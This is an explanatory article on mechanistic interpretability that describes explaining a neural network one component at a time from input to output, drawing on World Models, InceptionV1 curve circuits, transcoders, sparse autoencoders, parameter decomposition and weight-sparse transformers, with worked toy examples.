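# Explaining a model component by component, from input to output

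## What it means to explain a model one component at a time

A machine-learning model is a function that turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. What it computes depends on its parameters, a long list of numbers that an automatic training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Nobody decides what any one parameter is for. The people who train a model can therefore run and copy it without knowing how it does its task, which is what interpretability researchers try to find out.

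One way to explain a model is to divide it into components, explain the component that takes in the input, use that explanation to explain the next component, and continue to the output. A component is any part of the model that gets its own single explanation. Forward order is the order in which the model computes its components.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know every parameter of a neural network exactly, can repeat any experiment perfectly and can change any internal value at will, yet still do not understand the system. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), grants that the bare graph of a network's operations is a valid explanation of it, but not a concise or illuminating one. A useful explanation of a component therefore has to be shorter than the component's own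 arithmetic and use terms that a person already understands.

### A model as a chain of functions

For a model with three components, write

f = f3∘f2∘f1, which means f(x) = f3(f2(f1(x))).

The function furthest to the right acts first. With x for the input and y for the output, the steps are v1 = f1(x), then v2 = f2(v1), then y = f3(v2). The values v1 and v2 are at the interfaces, where the output of one component becomes the input of the next. A set of components is a decomposition of the model only if together they compute exactly what the model computes. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) ask for the same property and warn that if a model is divided badly, even perfect descriptions of the parts will not add up to an explanation of the whole. Most models can be divided in several competing ways.

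*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) illustrates the notation with a small agent that learned to drive in a car-racing game with a top-down view of the track. Its vision component, V, compresses each video frame into a short vector z. Its memory component, M, is a recurrent network, which carries a state h from each time step to the next. M was trained to predict the z of the next frame. The controller, C, chooses the action.

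| Component | Takes in | Gives out | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1: vision (V) | a video frame | z, 32 numbers | 4,348,547 (with the decoder that turns z back into a picture) |
| f2: memory (M) | the previous z, action and state | h, 256 numbers | 422,368 |
| f3: controller (C) | z and h together | steering, acceleration, brake | 867 |

C is very simple. Each of its three outputs is a weighted sum of the numbers in z and h, plus a constant. C has 867 parameters, of which 3 are constants and 864 are weights, so each output has 288 weights. Since z has 32 numbers, h must have 256.

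The agent is not quite a simple chain, because C takes z directly as well as h, and M depends on earlier time steps. The notation still works if x stands for all the frames and actions so far. Then f1 encodes every frame, f2 passes the latest z along unchanged and condenses the earlier ones into h, and f3 computes the action from z and h. With z alone, the agent averaged 632 points over 100 random tracks and wobbled on the bends. With both z and h, it averaged 906, just above the 900 at which the game counts as solved. So h adds something useful to C's input, but we can't tell from the scores what it is.

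Later systems have kept much of this design. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey with the same title as the earlier paper, describes the general form as an encoder that infers a hidden state from the history and a model that predicts how that state will change. The survey traces the idea through game-playing and control systems such as Dreamer and MuZero.

### Readable ends and an unreadable middle

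Anyone can see in a video frame that the road bends left, or say what a steering value does to the car, but people can't read the 32 numbers of z this way. Training set these numbers and nobody labelled them, so a person can't tell what a value of 0.7 in the ninth place means. A vector of this kind is a learned embedding. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026), a survey of robot learning, defines the space of such states as a compressed encoding of past interactions that suffices for predicting what comes next. This definition doesn't require the encoding to be understandable to people.

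Image classifiers are similar. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) suggest that much early work stuck to the input and output layers because their meaning is clear. The input gives colour values for each pixel, and the output gives named classes with probabilities. The input is readable as a whole picture, but they caution that a single pixel is a poor unit of explanation, since its meaning depends heavily on its neighbours and a mere change of brightness alters it.

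Readers can partly interpret the driving agent's z, because Ha and Schmidhuber trained V together with a decoder that redraws the frame from it. In the online version of the paper, readers can move each of the 32 numbers with a slider and watch the picture change. They can examine h in a similar but less direct way, by decoding the next z that M predicts from it. But a redrawn picture shows what information the vector holds, not which parts of it C uses. Some models also have no decoder. MuZero, as Zidan and colleagues describe it, learned to predict only the quantities that matter for planning, so its training did not require its state to hold enough information to redraw the scene.

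Designers can also make an interface readable on purpose. Jacovi, Hadash and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Gradient-Based Learning of Black-Box Function Interfaces*, trained a network to answer questions like "is 7.5 greater than 8.2?" by passing two numbers and an operator to an ordinary comparison program. The program accepts nothing else, so the values at the interface have to be numbers and an operator. In a second task, adding up handwritten digits, the network learned to identify the digits with 98.6% accuracy, although the training data contained no labels for individual digits. Most interfaces inside neural networks don't connect to a program that fixes what their values mean.

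### Why the first component comes first

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares explaining a model to reading a compiled program whose variable names are gone. A reader cannot interpret the line y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. Similarly, a parameter describes how one internal value affects a later one, and a person can interpret it only if they understand both values.

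f2 is hard to explain because its input v1 and its output v2 are both learned embeddings. A complete record of which v1 leads to which v2 would only link one list of unlabelled numbers to another. For example, a researcher could tabulate M's behaviour for every z in the training data and still not know whether M tracks the speed of the car or the curve of the road.

f1 has one readable side. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, note that researchers commonly print the first-layer parameters of vision models as small images, which works because those parameters attach directly to the red, green and blue of the picture. Parameters deeper in the network need context from elsewhere before they mean anything.

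f3 has a readable side too, its output, so why not begin there? One can, and some methods do work backwards. But the two ends are not equally informative. A researcher who studies f1 can choose the frames, changing the bend of the road while holding the grass and the car fixed, and see how z responds. A researcher who starts from C can sort embeddings only by the three numbers they lead to, and two quite different scenes that call for the same steering would look alike.

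### Lipton's decomposability

The standard name for understanding a model part by part is decomposability, a term from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton's example is a decision tree in which a node reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". He distinguishes decomposability from two other kinds of transparency: simulatability, where a person can hold the entire model in mind and work through it, and algorithmic transparency, where a person can understand the algorithm that trained it.

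Lipton adds the condition that the inputs themselves must be individually interpretable, which rules out even simple models if their inputs are heavily engineered or anonymous. C is a linear model with fewer than nine hundred parameters, and people would readily call it interpretable, but on its own it fails this condition because nobody knows what its 288 inputs are. Explaining the components in forward order is a way to meet the condition. Once an explanation of f1 has given v1 a readable description, f2 has interpretable inputs, and the same step can then be repeated for f3.

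Lipton warns that even in a decomposable model, such as a linear one, the weights can look intuitive and still be fragile. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Later papers define decomposability differently. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) extends it to neurons, layers and blocks, which is the sense that matters for chains of learned components. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) adds the requirement that a person understand every part without additional tools. Hardly any large neural network could meet that requirement, since all the work on them depends on tools.

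### What the explanation has to match

Explaining a component differs from explaining a prediction. If the agent steers left at one frame, a saliency map, which marks the pixels whose change would most affect the output, might highlight the kerb on the right. The map covers only that frame, and Lipton notes that moving a single pixel can produce a very different map. An explanation of V has to state what V computes for every frame in a stated range, including frames nobody has looked at yet. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, draw a similar distinction for language models between attribution graphs, which trace why a model behaved as it did on a specific example, and a global analysis that would let researchers reason about the model more broadly. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, compares the broader aim to explanation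 in biology, where a scientist finds the parts of a mechanism, works out what each does and shows how their organisation produces the phenomenon.

An explanation can also be wrong about the model even if it gets every output right. A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time agrees with the formula n(n+1)/2 on every input, but the formula doesn't describe how the program computes the sum. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness. They define a stronger property, explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate values that the explanation gives at each layer to closely match the model's own over a given distribution of inputs. In the notation above, behavioural faithfulness concerns only y, while explanatory faithfulness also concerns v1 and v2, so checking it requires a way to translate between readable symbols and vectors.

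Explaining components in forward order depends on the stronger property. The explanation of f2 relies on the description of v1 in the explanation of f1, so if that description is wrong, every later explanation starts from a false premise, even if the final steering value is correct. Agreement on ordinary inputs may not be enough to show that an explanation is right, either. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) also requires the explanation and the model to agree after the experimenter changes an internal variable of the model and makes the corresponding change in the explanation.

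### Terms and tools

A layer is one stage of a neural network's calculation. It typically multiplies a vector by a matrix of parameters and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The numbers that come out are the layer's activations.

Attention heads are components of transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models. A transformer keeps one vector for each token (a word or a piece of one). For each token, a head computes how much weight to give the other tokens it can access, then combines information from them in those proportions and moves it to that token. A layer usually has several heads running in parallel.

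The residual stream is the running vector that a transformer keeps for each token. Every layer adds its output to this vector instead of replacing it, so the stream after ten layers is the starting vector plus the outputs of those ten layers. A late layer can therefore use an early layer's output directly, much as C uses z without going through M.

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, often as a direction in an embedding. The term is hard to define precisely. Olah considers defining a feature as any function of the input, but objects that a detector for "car and cat" would then count as a feature just as much as a detector for cars.

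Researchers train a probe, a small model, to predict a known property from an embedding. For example, a probe might use the 32 numbers of z to predict whether the road bends left. A successful probe shows that the embedding contains this information, but not that later components use it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require evidence of use before saying that activations represent a property.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one feature that a person can name. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that anyone who uses the method already assumes that features are directions and that only a few are active at once.

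Activation patching tests whether a model uses an internal value. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies the value from one run into the other, and observes how the output changes. If copying z from a run on a left-hand bend into a run on a straight road makes the car turn left, then something in z affects the steering.

### The order of work

Gauderis and colleagues give the usual stages of reverse engineering as decomposition, description and validation. Forward order keeps the first and the last but spreads the description over several steps, because each component's description has to wait for the one before it:

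1. Choose the components and establish the order in which the model computes them.
2. Explain the first component, whose input a person can read.
3. Give meaning to the embedding that it passes on.
4. Explain each later component in terms of the explanations already in place, giving meaning to each new interface along the way.
5. Check the whole chain against the model, at the interfaces as well as at the output.

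## Choosing the components and their order

The driving agent already had separate components, because Ha and Schmidhuber trained vision, memory and control one after another. A large language model is trained as a single object, so whoever explains it has to decide where one component ends and the next begins. Rabiza distinguishes structural decomposition, which follows the form of the parts, from functional decomposition, which follows what they contribute to the whole. Scientists who study mechanisms start with a guess at the parts and refine it as they learn more. People who explain neural networks have to do the same, since they may not notice a poor division until they try to describe the pieces.

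### Parts that the architecture supplies

The easiest way to divide a model into components is to follow its code. This requires no training, and running the components in order always reproduces the model. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) write a decomposition as a list of programs. A linear layer, a ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zeros) and a second linear layer could be listed as three components or as one. The first few components on the list form a prefix.

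Modules are the largest pieces of this kind. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey et al., 2026) argues that very different world models share an encoder and a transition, the part that moves the hidden state forward in time. Some also have parts that reconstruct the observation, predict rewards or choose actions. The paper's software gives all these models a common set of named parts, although the paper demonstrates the full range of analyses on only one model, I-JEPA. ESMFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, also has distinct modules. A module is easier to explain when its job is known, or at least the kind of input and output it has. But a module can contain hundreds of millions of parameters, which makes explaining it nearly as hard as explaining the whole model.

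Layers and attention heads are smaller, but they may be the wrong components. Gauderis and colleagues point out that a computation spread over several layers can often be rewritten to use fewer, or more, so the number of layers is an implementation choice. Researchers have also found circuits that span layers, so a single layer might contain half of one computation and parts of several others.

Heads have the same problem. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided the attention layers of a small language model by function and found that the resulting pieces typically spanned several heads. A head-by-head explanation of that model would describe the same function several times, each time incompletely. Neurons are smaller than heads, and many respond to unrelated things. One suspected cause is superposition, where a model represents more features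 than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap.

When an architectural division is bad, either one component's description becomes a list of unrelated roles, or several components have nearly the same description and removing any one of them has little effect.

### Features that a second network finds

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders or transcoders to learn new components instead of using the architecture's own small units. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a single embedding, while a transcoder imitates a step of the computation by predicting a layer's output from its input. The transcoder does this with a large list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature responds to something specific in the input and adds something specific to the output, so a researcher can treat it as a component.

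These methods require a second round of training, and their features add up to only approximately what the layer computes, so the result is a replacement model and only roughly a decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues credit these methods with significant advances in understanding what models represent, but object that the learned functions have a different form from the network's own. This makes it hard to trace an explanation back to the parameters, and therefore to edit the model precisely or predict how it will behave on other data.

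The resulting circuits can also be very large. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) review earlier work in which circuits of sparse-autoencoder features needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behaviour. Transcoders that span layers have given cleaner circuits on production models, but each circuit covers a single prompt and doesn't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do.

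The best-known symptom of a bad division here is feature splitting, where a longer list of features yields finer ones. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, give the example of a layer that only applies one linear map. A researcher can keep enlarging the transcoder for this layer, and the features will keep getting narrower and less often active while the training score improves, even though the layer still does only one thing. If the number of components grows whenever the list does, that number reflects a setting of the method. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) concludes more generally that activation-based methods have not yet produced a canonical way to factor a model into reusable mechanisms.

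### Components found in the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the model's weights instead of its activations. Stochastic parameter decomposition, the 2025 method, starts by writing each weight matrix W as a sum:

W ≈ u1v1ᵀ + u2v2ᵀ + … + uCvCᵀ

Each term is a subcomponent. It measures how far the incoming vector points along one direction, v, and writes that amount along another direction, u. The number of terms, C, can exceed the number of rows or columns in W, so the method can separate features in superposition.

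Many different sums give the same matrix, so the method also asks that the model need as few subcomponents as possible on any one input. For each subcomponent, a small network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. The training procedure then multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1, and checks whether the model still gives its original output. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact. One with g = 0 can end up anywhere between full strength and complete removal. A penalty pushes every g towards 0, so that g stays high only where weakening the subcomponent would change the output.

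Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested this on toy models small enough that they could work out most of the right answers beforehand. One model represented five features in two dimensions. The method used five of its 20 subcomponents, one per feature, and the rest shrank to nearly zero. They then inserted a layer that passes its two-dimensional input on unchanged, a simple case of the linear layer that causes feature splitting. The method used two subcomponents for this layer, the fewest that can add up to its matrix.

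In a third toy model, which computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons, the way the matrices split depended on the strength of the penalty on g. At a good setting, the matrix leading into the neurons split into 100 subcomponents, one per function. The matrix leading out split into 50 subcomponents that were always active together, so they count as one component. When the penalty was too weak, a single input feature activated many subcomponents at once. When it was too strong, the outgoing matrix broke into about 100 fragments, and the weakened model no longer reproduced the original outputs well.

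An older method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, also divided that outgoing matrix into 100 components. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think this was a mistake caused by a poorly chosen setting, but they were unsure of the right answer before running their own method. Since two closely related methods disagreed about one matrix in a toy model, the right division will be even harder to recognise in a real model.

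The 2026 successor, adversarial parameter decomposition, works on a complete language model, though a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. It mainly changes how to test whether subcomponents are dispensable. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) explain why in the web edition of the paper. Suppose two subcomponents cancel each other out. Removing both leaves the output as it was, but removing either one changes it, so neither is unused. Unimportant subcomponents should therefore be removable in every combination. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so the training procedure tries random ones and also searches for those that do the most damage.

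Bushnaq and colleagues used this method to find, for example, two subcomponents in one attention layer that together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". They report less feature splitting than with transcoders and about the same interpretability. One drawback is that the training objective has five terms, and the researchers aren't confident that they chose the best ones. Another is that each subcomponent lies within a single matrix, so a mechanism that spans several matrices needs a further step to group its pieces, although the researchers rarely found this necessary.

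According to a comment under the LessWrong post on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, another difficulty is that the method might in practice fail to separate two circuits that are both active on a large share of tokens. This is plausible because the method tells components apart by finding inputs where the model can do without one of them, and there may be few such inputs when both circuits are active so often.

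### Training a model to come apart

The methods so far divide a model that has already been trained. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, instead trained transformers on Python code under a constraint that makes them easier to divide. After each training update, they set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. They start with dense matrices and gradually allow fewer nonzero entries, until only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many places.

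The components are individual neurons, channels of an attention head, and points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The connections are the nonzero weights. To find the circuit for a task, a pruning algorithm searches for the smallest set of components that can still do the task with every other component frozen at its average value. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predict text equally well.

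One circuit, which closes a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a paper from 2026, examines single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

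Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to be as capable as frontier models. An explanation of a sparse model also applies only to that model. To connect sparse models with existing ones, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the activations of the two. When they switched the quote-type signal in the sparse model and transferred the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other quotation mark. A second experiment, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Even in sparse models, the division into components is imperfect, especially on harder tasks, where a concept may still be spread over several nodes that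 also have other functions.

### Preferring the shortest faithful explanation

A model can be divided in many ways, so we need a criterion for choosing between them. Gauderis and colleagues propose choosing the shortest explanation that is both compositional, meaning that the described parts combine into the whole, and faithful to the model's internal computation. They measure length as the total number of bits needed to describe how the parts connect, describe what each part computes, and relate the parts to concepts that people have. The first two quantities depend only on the model. A compressive refinement is a new division that lowers the sum of these two while leaving the model's function unchanged.

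Their worked example is a linear classifier with 64 input numbers, split into groups of 8, 24 and 32, and four output scores, two for animals and two for colours. They count 8 bits for each parameter and 16 for each box or wire in the diagram.

| Division | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix from all inputs to all outputs | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| A shared part for the first two groups, feeding both an animal part and a colour part | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
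| The same, but the colour part reads only the third group | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The third division has one fewer wire and eight fewer parameters than the second. It still computes the same function because the colour part's output didn't really depend on what it received from the shared part. The shorter description is also more informative because it shows that the model handles animals and colours separately.

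The third cost is the weak point because it depends on the reader and nobody knows how to measure it well. A division can save bits by using parts that are harder to understand, but under the paper's criterion it is an improvement only if the saving is at least as large as the added difficulty. The idea that short descriptions tend to be understandable is a conjecture, though Gauderis and colleagues point to some practical evidence for it. They don't test their criterion on a real network.

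Their comparison of existing methods is useful even without the bits. Using attention heads as components keeps an exact link to the original model but misses anything that crosses the heads' boundaries. Transcoders fitted one layer at a time miss regularities that span layers. Methods that match only the final output are even less constrained, but their parts need not correspond to anything at a particular place in the original. This last weakness is serious when explaining a model in forward order, because each explanation has to connect to the next at an interface that exists in the model. A sensible compromise is to use the architecture's modules for the outer chain and look for finer components inside each one.

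### When the model is not a simple chain

Few models are simple chains in which each component uses only the output of the one before it. In a transformer, the residual stream provides skip connections past layers, so the components form a more general graph. A graph without loops always has a topological order, in which each component comes after all those whose outputs it uses. There may be several such orders. For example, heads in the same layer can go in any order because none of them uses another's output.

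Palumbo and colleagues show how to turn any such graph into a true chain. Each step passes on a record of all the values computed so far instead of just the latest one. For the driving agent at a single moment, with the earlier memory treated as part of the input x, the record grows like this:

{x} → {x, z} → {x, z, h} → {x, z, h, y}

The vision component adds z to the record, the memory adds h, and the controller reads both and adds the action y. A last step picks out y. The controller's direct access to z no longer breaks the chain, because z is still in the record. But the interfaces grow, and the researcher has to track the meaning of every earlier value that a later component reads.

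Replacing parallel components one at a time can hide errors in their explanations. Suppose two heads both copy the type of quotation mark to the end of a string, but the explanation of each head wrongly omits this. If a researcher replaces either head alone with its explanation, the output doesn't change, because the other head still supplies the information. The error appears only when the researcher replaces both heads together.

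Palumbo and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to merge the duplicates into a single component, but then they can't be checked separately. The more general one is to replace components in every possible combination, but 12 heads already have 4,096 combinations, and they say that their test can't be run efficiently in its present form. One way to handle so many combinations is to search for damaging ones, as adversarial parameter decomposition does.

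Loops need another treatment, because a component that depends on its own earlier output has no place in a topological order. The solution is to unroll the loop in time. If s is the state, z the encoded observation and a the action, a recurrent model computes

s(t+1) = τ(s(t), z(t), a(t)),

and each time step becomes a separate stretch of the chain with its own copy of the transition τ. The software by Challagundla and colleagues follows this scheme and labels every activation with the name of its component and its time step. All copies of τ have the same parameters, so one explanation should cover them all. Still, the states that reach τ after 500 steps may look quite unlike the early ones, so it's worth testing the explanation at both.

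These models can also run on their own predictions, without new observations. Then only the starting state is directly linked to anything a person can see, and we have to trace that state's meaning through every later step. The loop in text generation is easier to explain because the language model feeds back a token that anyone can read.

### Starting at the input, the output or the middle

An explanation can also start from the output end. The logit lens takes the residual stream partway through a language model and applies the model's final step, which turns a vector into scores for the next token, to see which tokens already score highest. It needs no extra training and tends to work best in late layers, where the vectors are already close to the form that the final step normally receives. Backward attribution starts from one output, works out how much each component contributed to it,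 and then does the same for those components.

The main advantage of starting at the output is that the search can focus on what matters to the behavior being explained. A first component may represent thousands of things, and only a few of them help explain why a model closes a bracket. In the sparse transformers' quotation-mark circuit, for example, four central components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could trace this circuit without any data about the task. They expect that to be difficult for a circuit that tracks how deeply a Python list is nested, where six channels have 283 connections and some less important components add 1,217 more.

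The backward approach describes a component by its role in one behaviour, so it can miss other things the component does on other inputs. When Gao and colleagues examined the nodes of the quotation-mark circuit across all their training data, they found that only some kept a single meaning.

Researchers can also start in the middle, by training a probe or a sparse autoencoder on one layer and then checking which inputs activate a feature and what changing the feature does. This suits a narrow question, such as whether a model keeps track of the type of a quotation mark, and it may be the only practical option in a very large model. But the components before and after that layer remain unexplained, so researchers don't learn how the model computes the information or what it does with it.

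Forward order is better for explaining the whole model, or one behaviour over a wide range of inputs, if the chain is short enough to finish. It also combines well with the backward approach. Gao and colleagues used the output to select the relevant components, then described the bracket circuit from the input onward. The model detects opening brackets, a head averages this signal over the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Because the model takes an average, they predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, as did dense models of similar ability.

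## Explaining the first component and building the next one on it

Once a researcher has explained the first component, they can use that explanation to translate the second component's weights, so that the weights apply to named properties instead of unlabelled numbers.

Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides from 2020, divides reverse engineering into two steps, which he calls "not at all easy": understand the neurons, then understand the weights that connect them. For a chain of components, the work splits into five steps:

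1. Describe what each output of the first component responds to, in terms of the readable input.
2. Name each output.
3. Rewrite the next component's weights in terms of those names.
4. Read off the rule that the rewritten weights express.
5. Test the rule on inputs that played no part in finding it.

The second component's outputs now have names too, so the researcher can go back to step 3 for the third component.

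### An example with two edges

Suppose the first component takes a small picture as input and outputs two numbers. A picture with only a vertical edge gives (1, 1), and one with only a horizontal edge gives (1, −1). A picture with both gives the sum, (2, 0), and a blank one gives (0, 0). The researcher names the direction (1, 1) "vertical edge" and the direction (1, −1) "horizontal edge". Training could have produced other directions for the same two properties, so the numbers have no meaning on their own.

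The second component is a single unit with weights (2, 0), a bias of −3 and a ReLU. If it receives the numbers p and q, it computes

ReLU(2p + 0q − 3).

So the unit doubles the first number and ignores the second, which is correct but useless to someone who doesn't know what the two numbers stand for. To translate, let a be the strength of the vertical edge and b the strength of the horizontal one. The embedding is then

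a(1, 1) + b(1, −1) = (a + b, a − b),

and the unit computes ReLU(2(a + b) − 3), or ReLU(2a + 2b − 3). In named terms its weights are (2, 2). Each of these is the dot product of the raw weights with one of the named directions. For example, (2, 0)·(1, −1) = 2.

| Picture | Embedding | Before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | (0, 0) | −3 | 0 |
| Vertical edge only | (1, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| Horizontal edge only | (1, −1) | −1 | 0 |
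| Both edges | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The unit is active only when both edges are present. The second number is the difference between the two edge strengths, so the zero in the raw weights means that the unit responds to both edges in the same way.

The last step is to test this rule on new pictures. So far every edge has had a strength of 0 or 1, but a vertical edge with unusually high contrast might give (1.6, 1.6). The unit then computes 3.2 − 3 = 0.2, so it is active without any horizontal edge. A better rule is that the unit is active when the total edge strength exceeds 1.5.

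The translation also depends on the researcher having named everything the first component writes. Suppose it writes a third property, "red", as (1, 0), and the researcher misses it. Red adds 2 to the unit's sum, so a red picture with a single edge activates the unit. The rule is therefore wrong, even though the arithmetic for the two edges was right.

### Early vision in InceptionV1

In 2020 and 2021, a group at OpenAI worked this way on InceptionV1, an older network that sorts photographs into categories. The network is convolutional, meaning each layer applies the same detectors at every position in the picture. The weights from one neuron to another therefore form a small grid, with one weight for each relative position.

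In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) sorted the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families. They labelled each neuron with a feature visualisation, a picture whose pixels are optimised to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. These labels don't capture everything a neuron does. The researchers also looked at photographs that activate each neuron and at its strongest connections to the layers before and after.

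| Layer | Some of the things its neurons respond to | What they are built from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edges at an exact position, colour contrasts | Pixels |
| 2 | Edges at roughly the right position, whichever side is dark | Several first-layer edge detectors |
| 3 | Lines, corners, tiny curves | Edge detectors at neighbouring positions |
| 4 | Curves, small circles, absence of colour | Lines, tiny curves, colour detectors |
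| 5 | Larger curves, object boundaries, parted fur | Curves, changes of texture and colour |

The second layer gives the simplest example of the procedure. An edge detector in the first layer responds only if a particular side of the edge is dark, but these detectors usually come in pairs with opposite weights. A neuron in the second layer has positive weights from both detectors in a pair, so it responds whichever side is dark. In the fourth layer, almost all the large weights into a "black and white" neuron are negative, and these come from colour detectors, so the neuron responds roughly when none of those colours is present.

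The evidence for these names is uneven. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied some neurons for months and others for a few minutes, and they describe many of the families as categories of convenience. Many neurons in the fifth layer are hard to describe briefly. Some seem to be an early step toward detecting an animal's body part but also respond to many other things.

### Curve detectors and a copy written by hand

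The most thorough work concerned ten neurons in the fifth layer that each respond to curves in a particular orientation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) explains how the network builds these curve detectors, mainly from lines and smaller curves. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation form a five-by-five grid. The positive weights lie along an arc, with small negative or zero weights around them, so the later neuron activates when there are short pieces of curve all along the arc, each pointing in the right direction. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. The pattern rotates with the orientation of the later neuron, so one explanation covers the whole family.

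Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, tested the names on drawings that the network had never seen. They varied the orientation and radius of a drawn curve and measured each neuron's response. The best drawings activated a neuron up to 24 standard deviations more than the average photograph did. As they rotated a picture, one neuron gradually became inactive and the neuron for the next orientation became active. Drawings of sharp angles activated the neurons less, but the response grew as the researchers rounded the corner into a curve. But barely visible changes to a drawing could also alter the response by several standard deviations.

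To test the rules as well as the names, the group wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network from their explanation alone. According to Olah's slides, the program covered hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in the curve detectors. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested the original neurons and the rebuilt ones on drawn curves and found that they responded similarly across a range of radii and orientations.

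This is a demanding test of a forward explanation because each handwritten layer has to work with the output of the one before it, as the line detectors do with the edge detectors. A serious mistake in an early layer would probably spoil the curve detectors. But the copy doesn't handle colours and textures as well as the original. Agreement on drawn curves also doesn't show what the original network's many small weights do, and the group didn't explain those weights.

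### Wheels below, windows above

A neuron deeper in the network responds to cars. Its weights from the previous layer are positive for window detectors in the upper part of the grid and for wheel detectors in the lower part. *Visualizing Weights* confirms this with a feature visualisation for each position in the grid, which combines all the weights at that position. The neuron therefore responds to windows above wheels, and an upside-down car should activate it less.

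This explanation is less complete than the one for curves. The curve detectors are close enough to the input that Cammarata, Goh and colleagues could trace every path back to the pixels. The car neuron is many layers later, and its explanation takes the wheel and window detectors as given. Researchers named these detectors by looking at what activates them, not by working out the rules for each layer from the first one onward, so the car circuit provides only one step of an explanation from input to output.

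Researchers can still test a rule of this kind by editing the network. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and the pathways join in neurons that respond to both. When the group removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right, as the explanation predicts. This result also shows that the network uses the detector.

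### Skipping over a component

To connect two neurons that aren't in adjacent layers, researchers usually multiply the weight matrices between them and ignore any ReLU on the way. The curve grids above were computed this way because InceptionV1 has a narrow intermediate layer at that point, and the neurons in such layers often have several meanings.

The shortcut fails when the ReLU matters. *Visualizing Weights* gives the example of a neuron that detects a boundary between coarse and fine texture, whichever side is the fine one. It does so by adding up two kinds of detector, one for each arrangement. An earlier neuron that responds to fine texture excites one kind and inhibits the other. In simplified form, the boundary neuron computes

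ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h),

which equals the size of h, whatever its sign. The multiplied weights give h − h = 0, so the earlier neuron seems to have no influence at all, although it has a strong one. Explaining each component in turn avoids the mistake, because the two kinds of detector get their own names before anyone adds them up.

### From tokens to transcoder features

The first component of a language model is a lookup table that gives each token in the vocabulary its own learned embedding. A person can't read the embeddings, but each one belongs to a known token. A researcher can therefore calculate how strongly each token would directly activate any later component that reads the residual stream.

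*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) did this for transcoder features. Its transcoders replace a transformer's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one token's vector at a time. Every feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature responds to the incoming vector, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the output. The researchers scored each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of its embedding with a feature's encoder vector. For one feature in the first layer of GPT2-small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". These are pieces of European surnames, mostly Polish ones, so the feature probably responds to such names. The researchers could infer this without running the model on any text.

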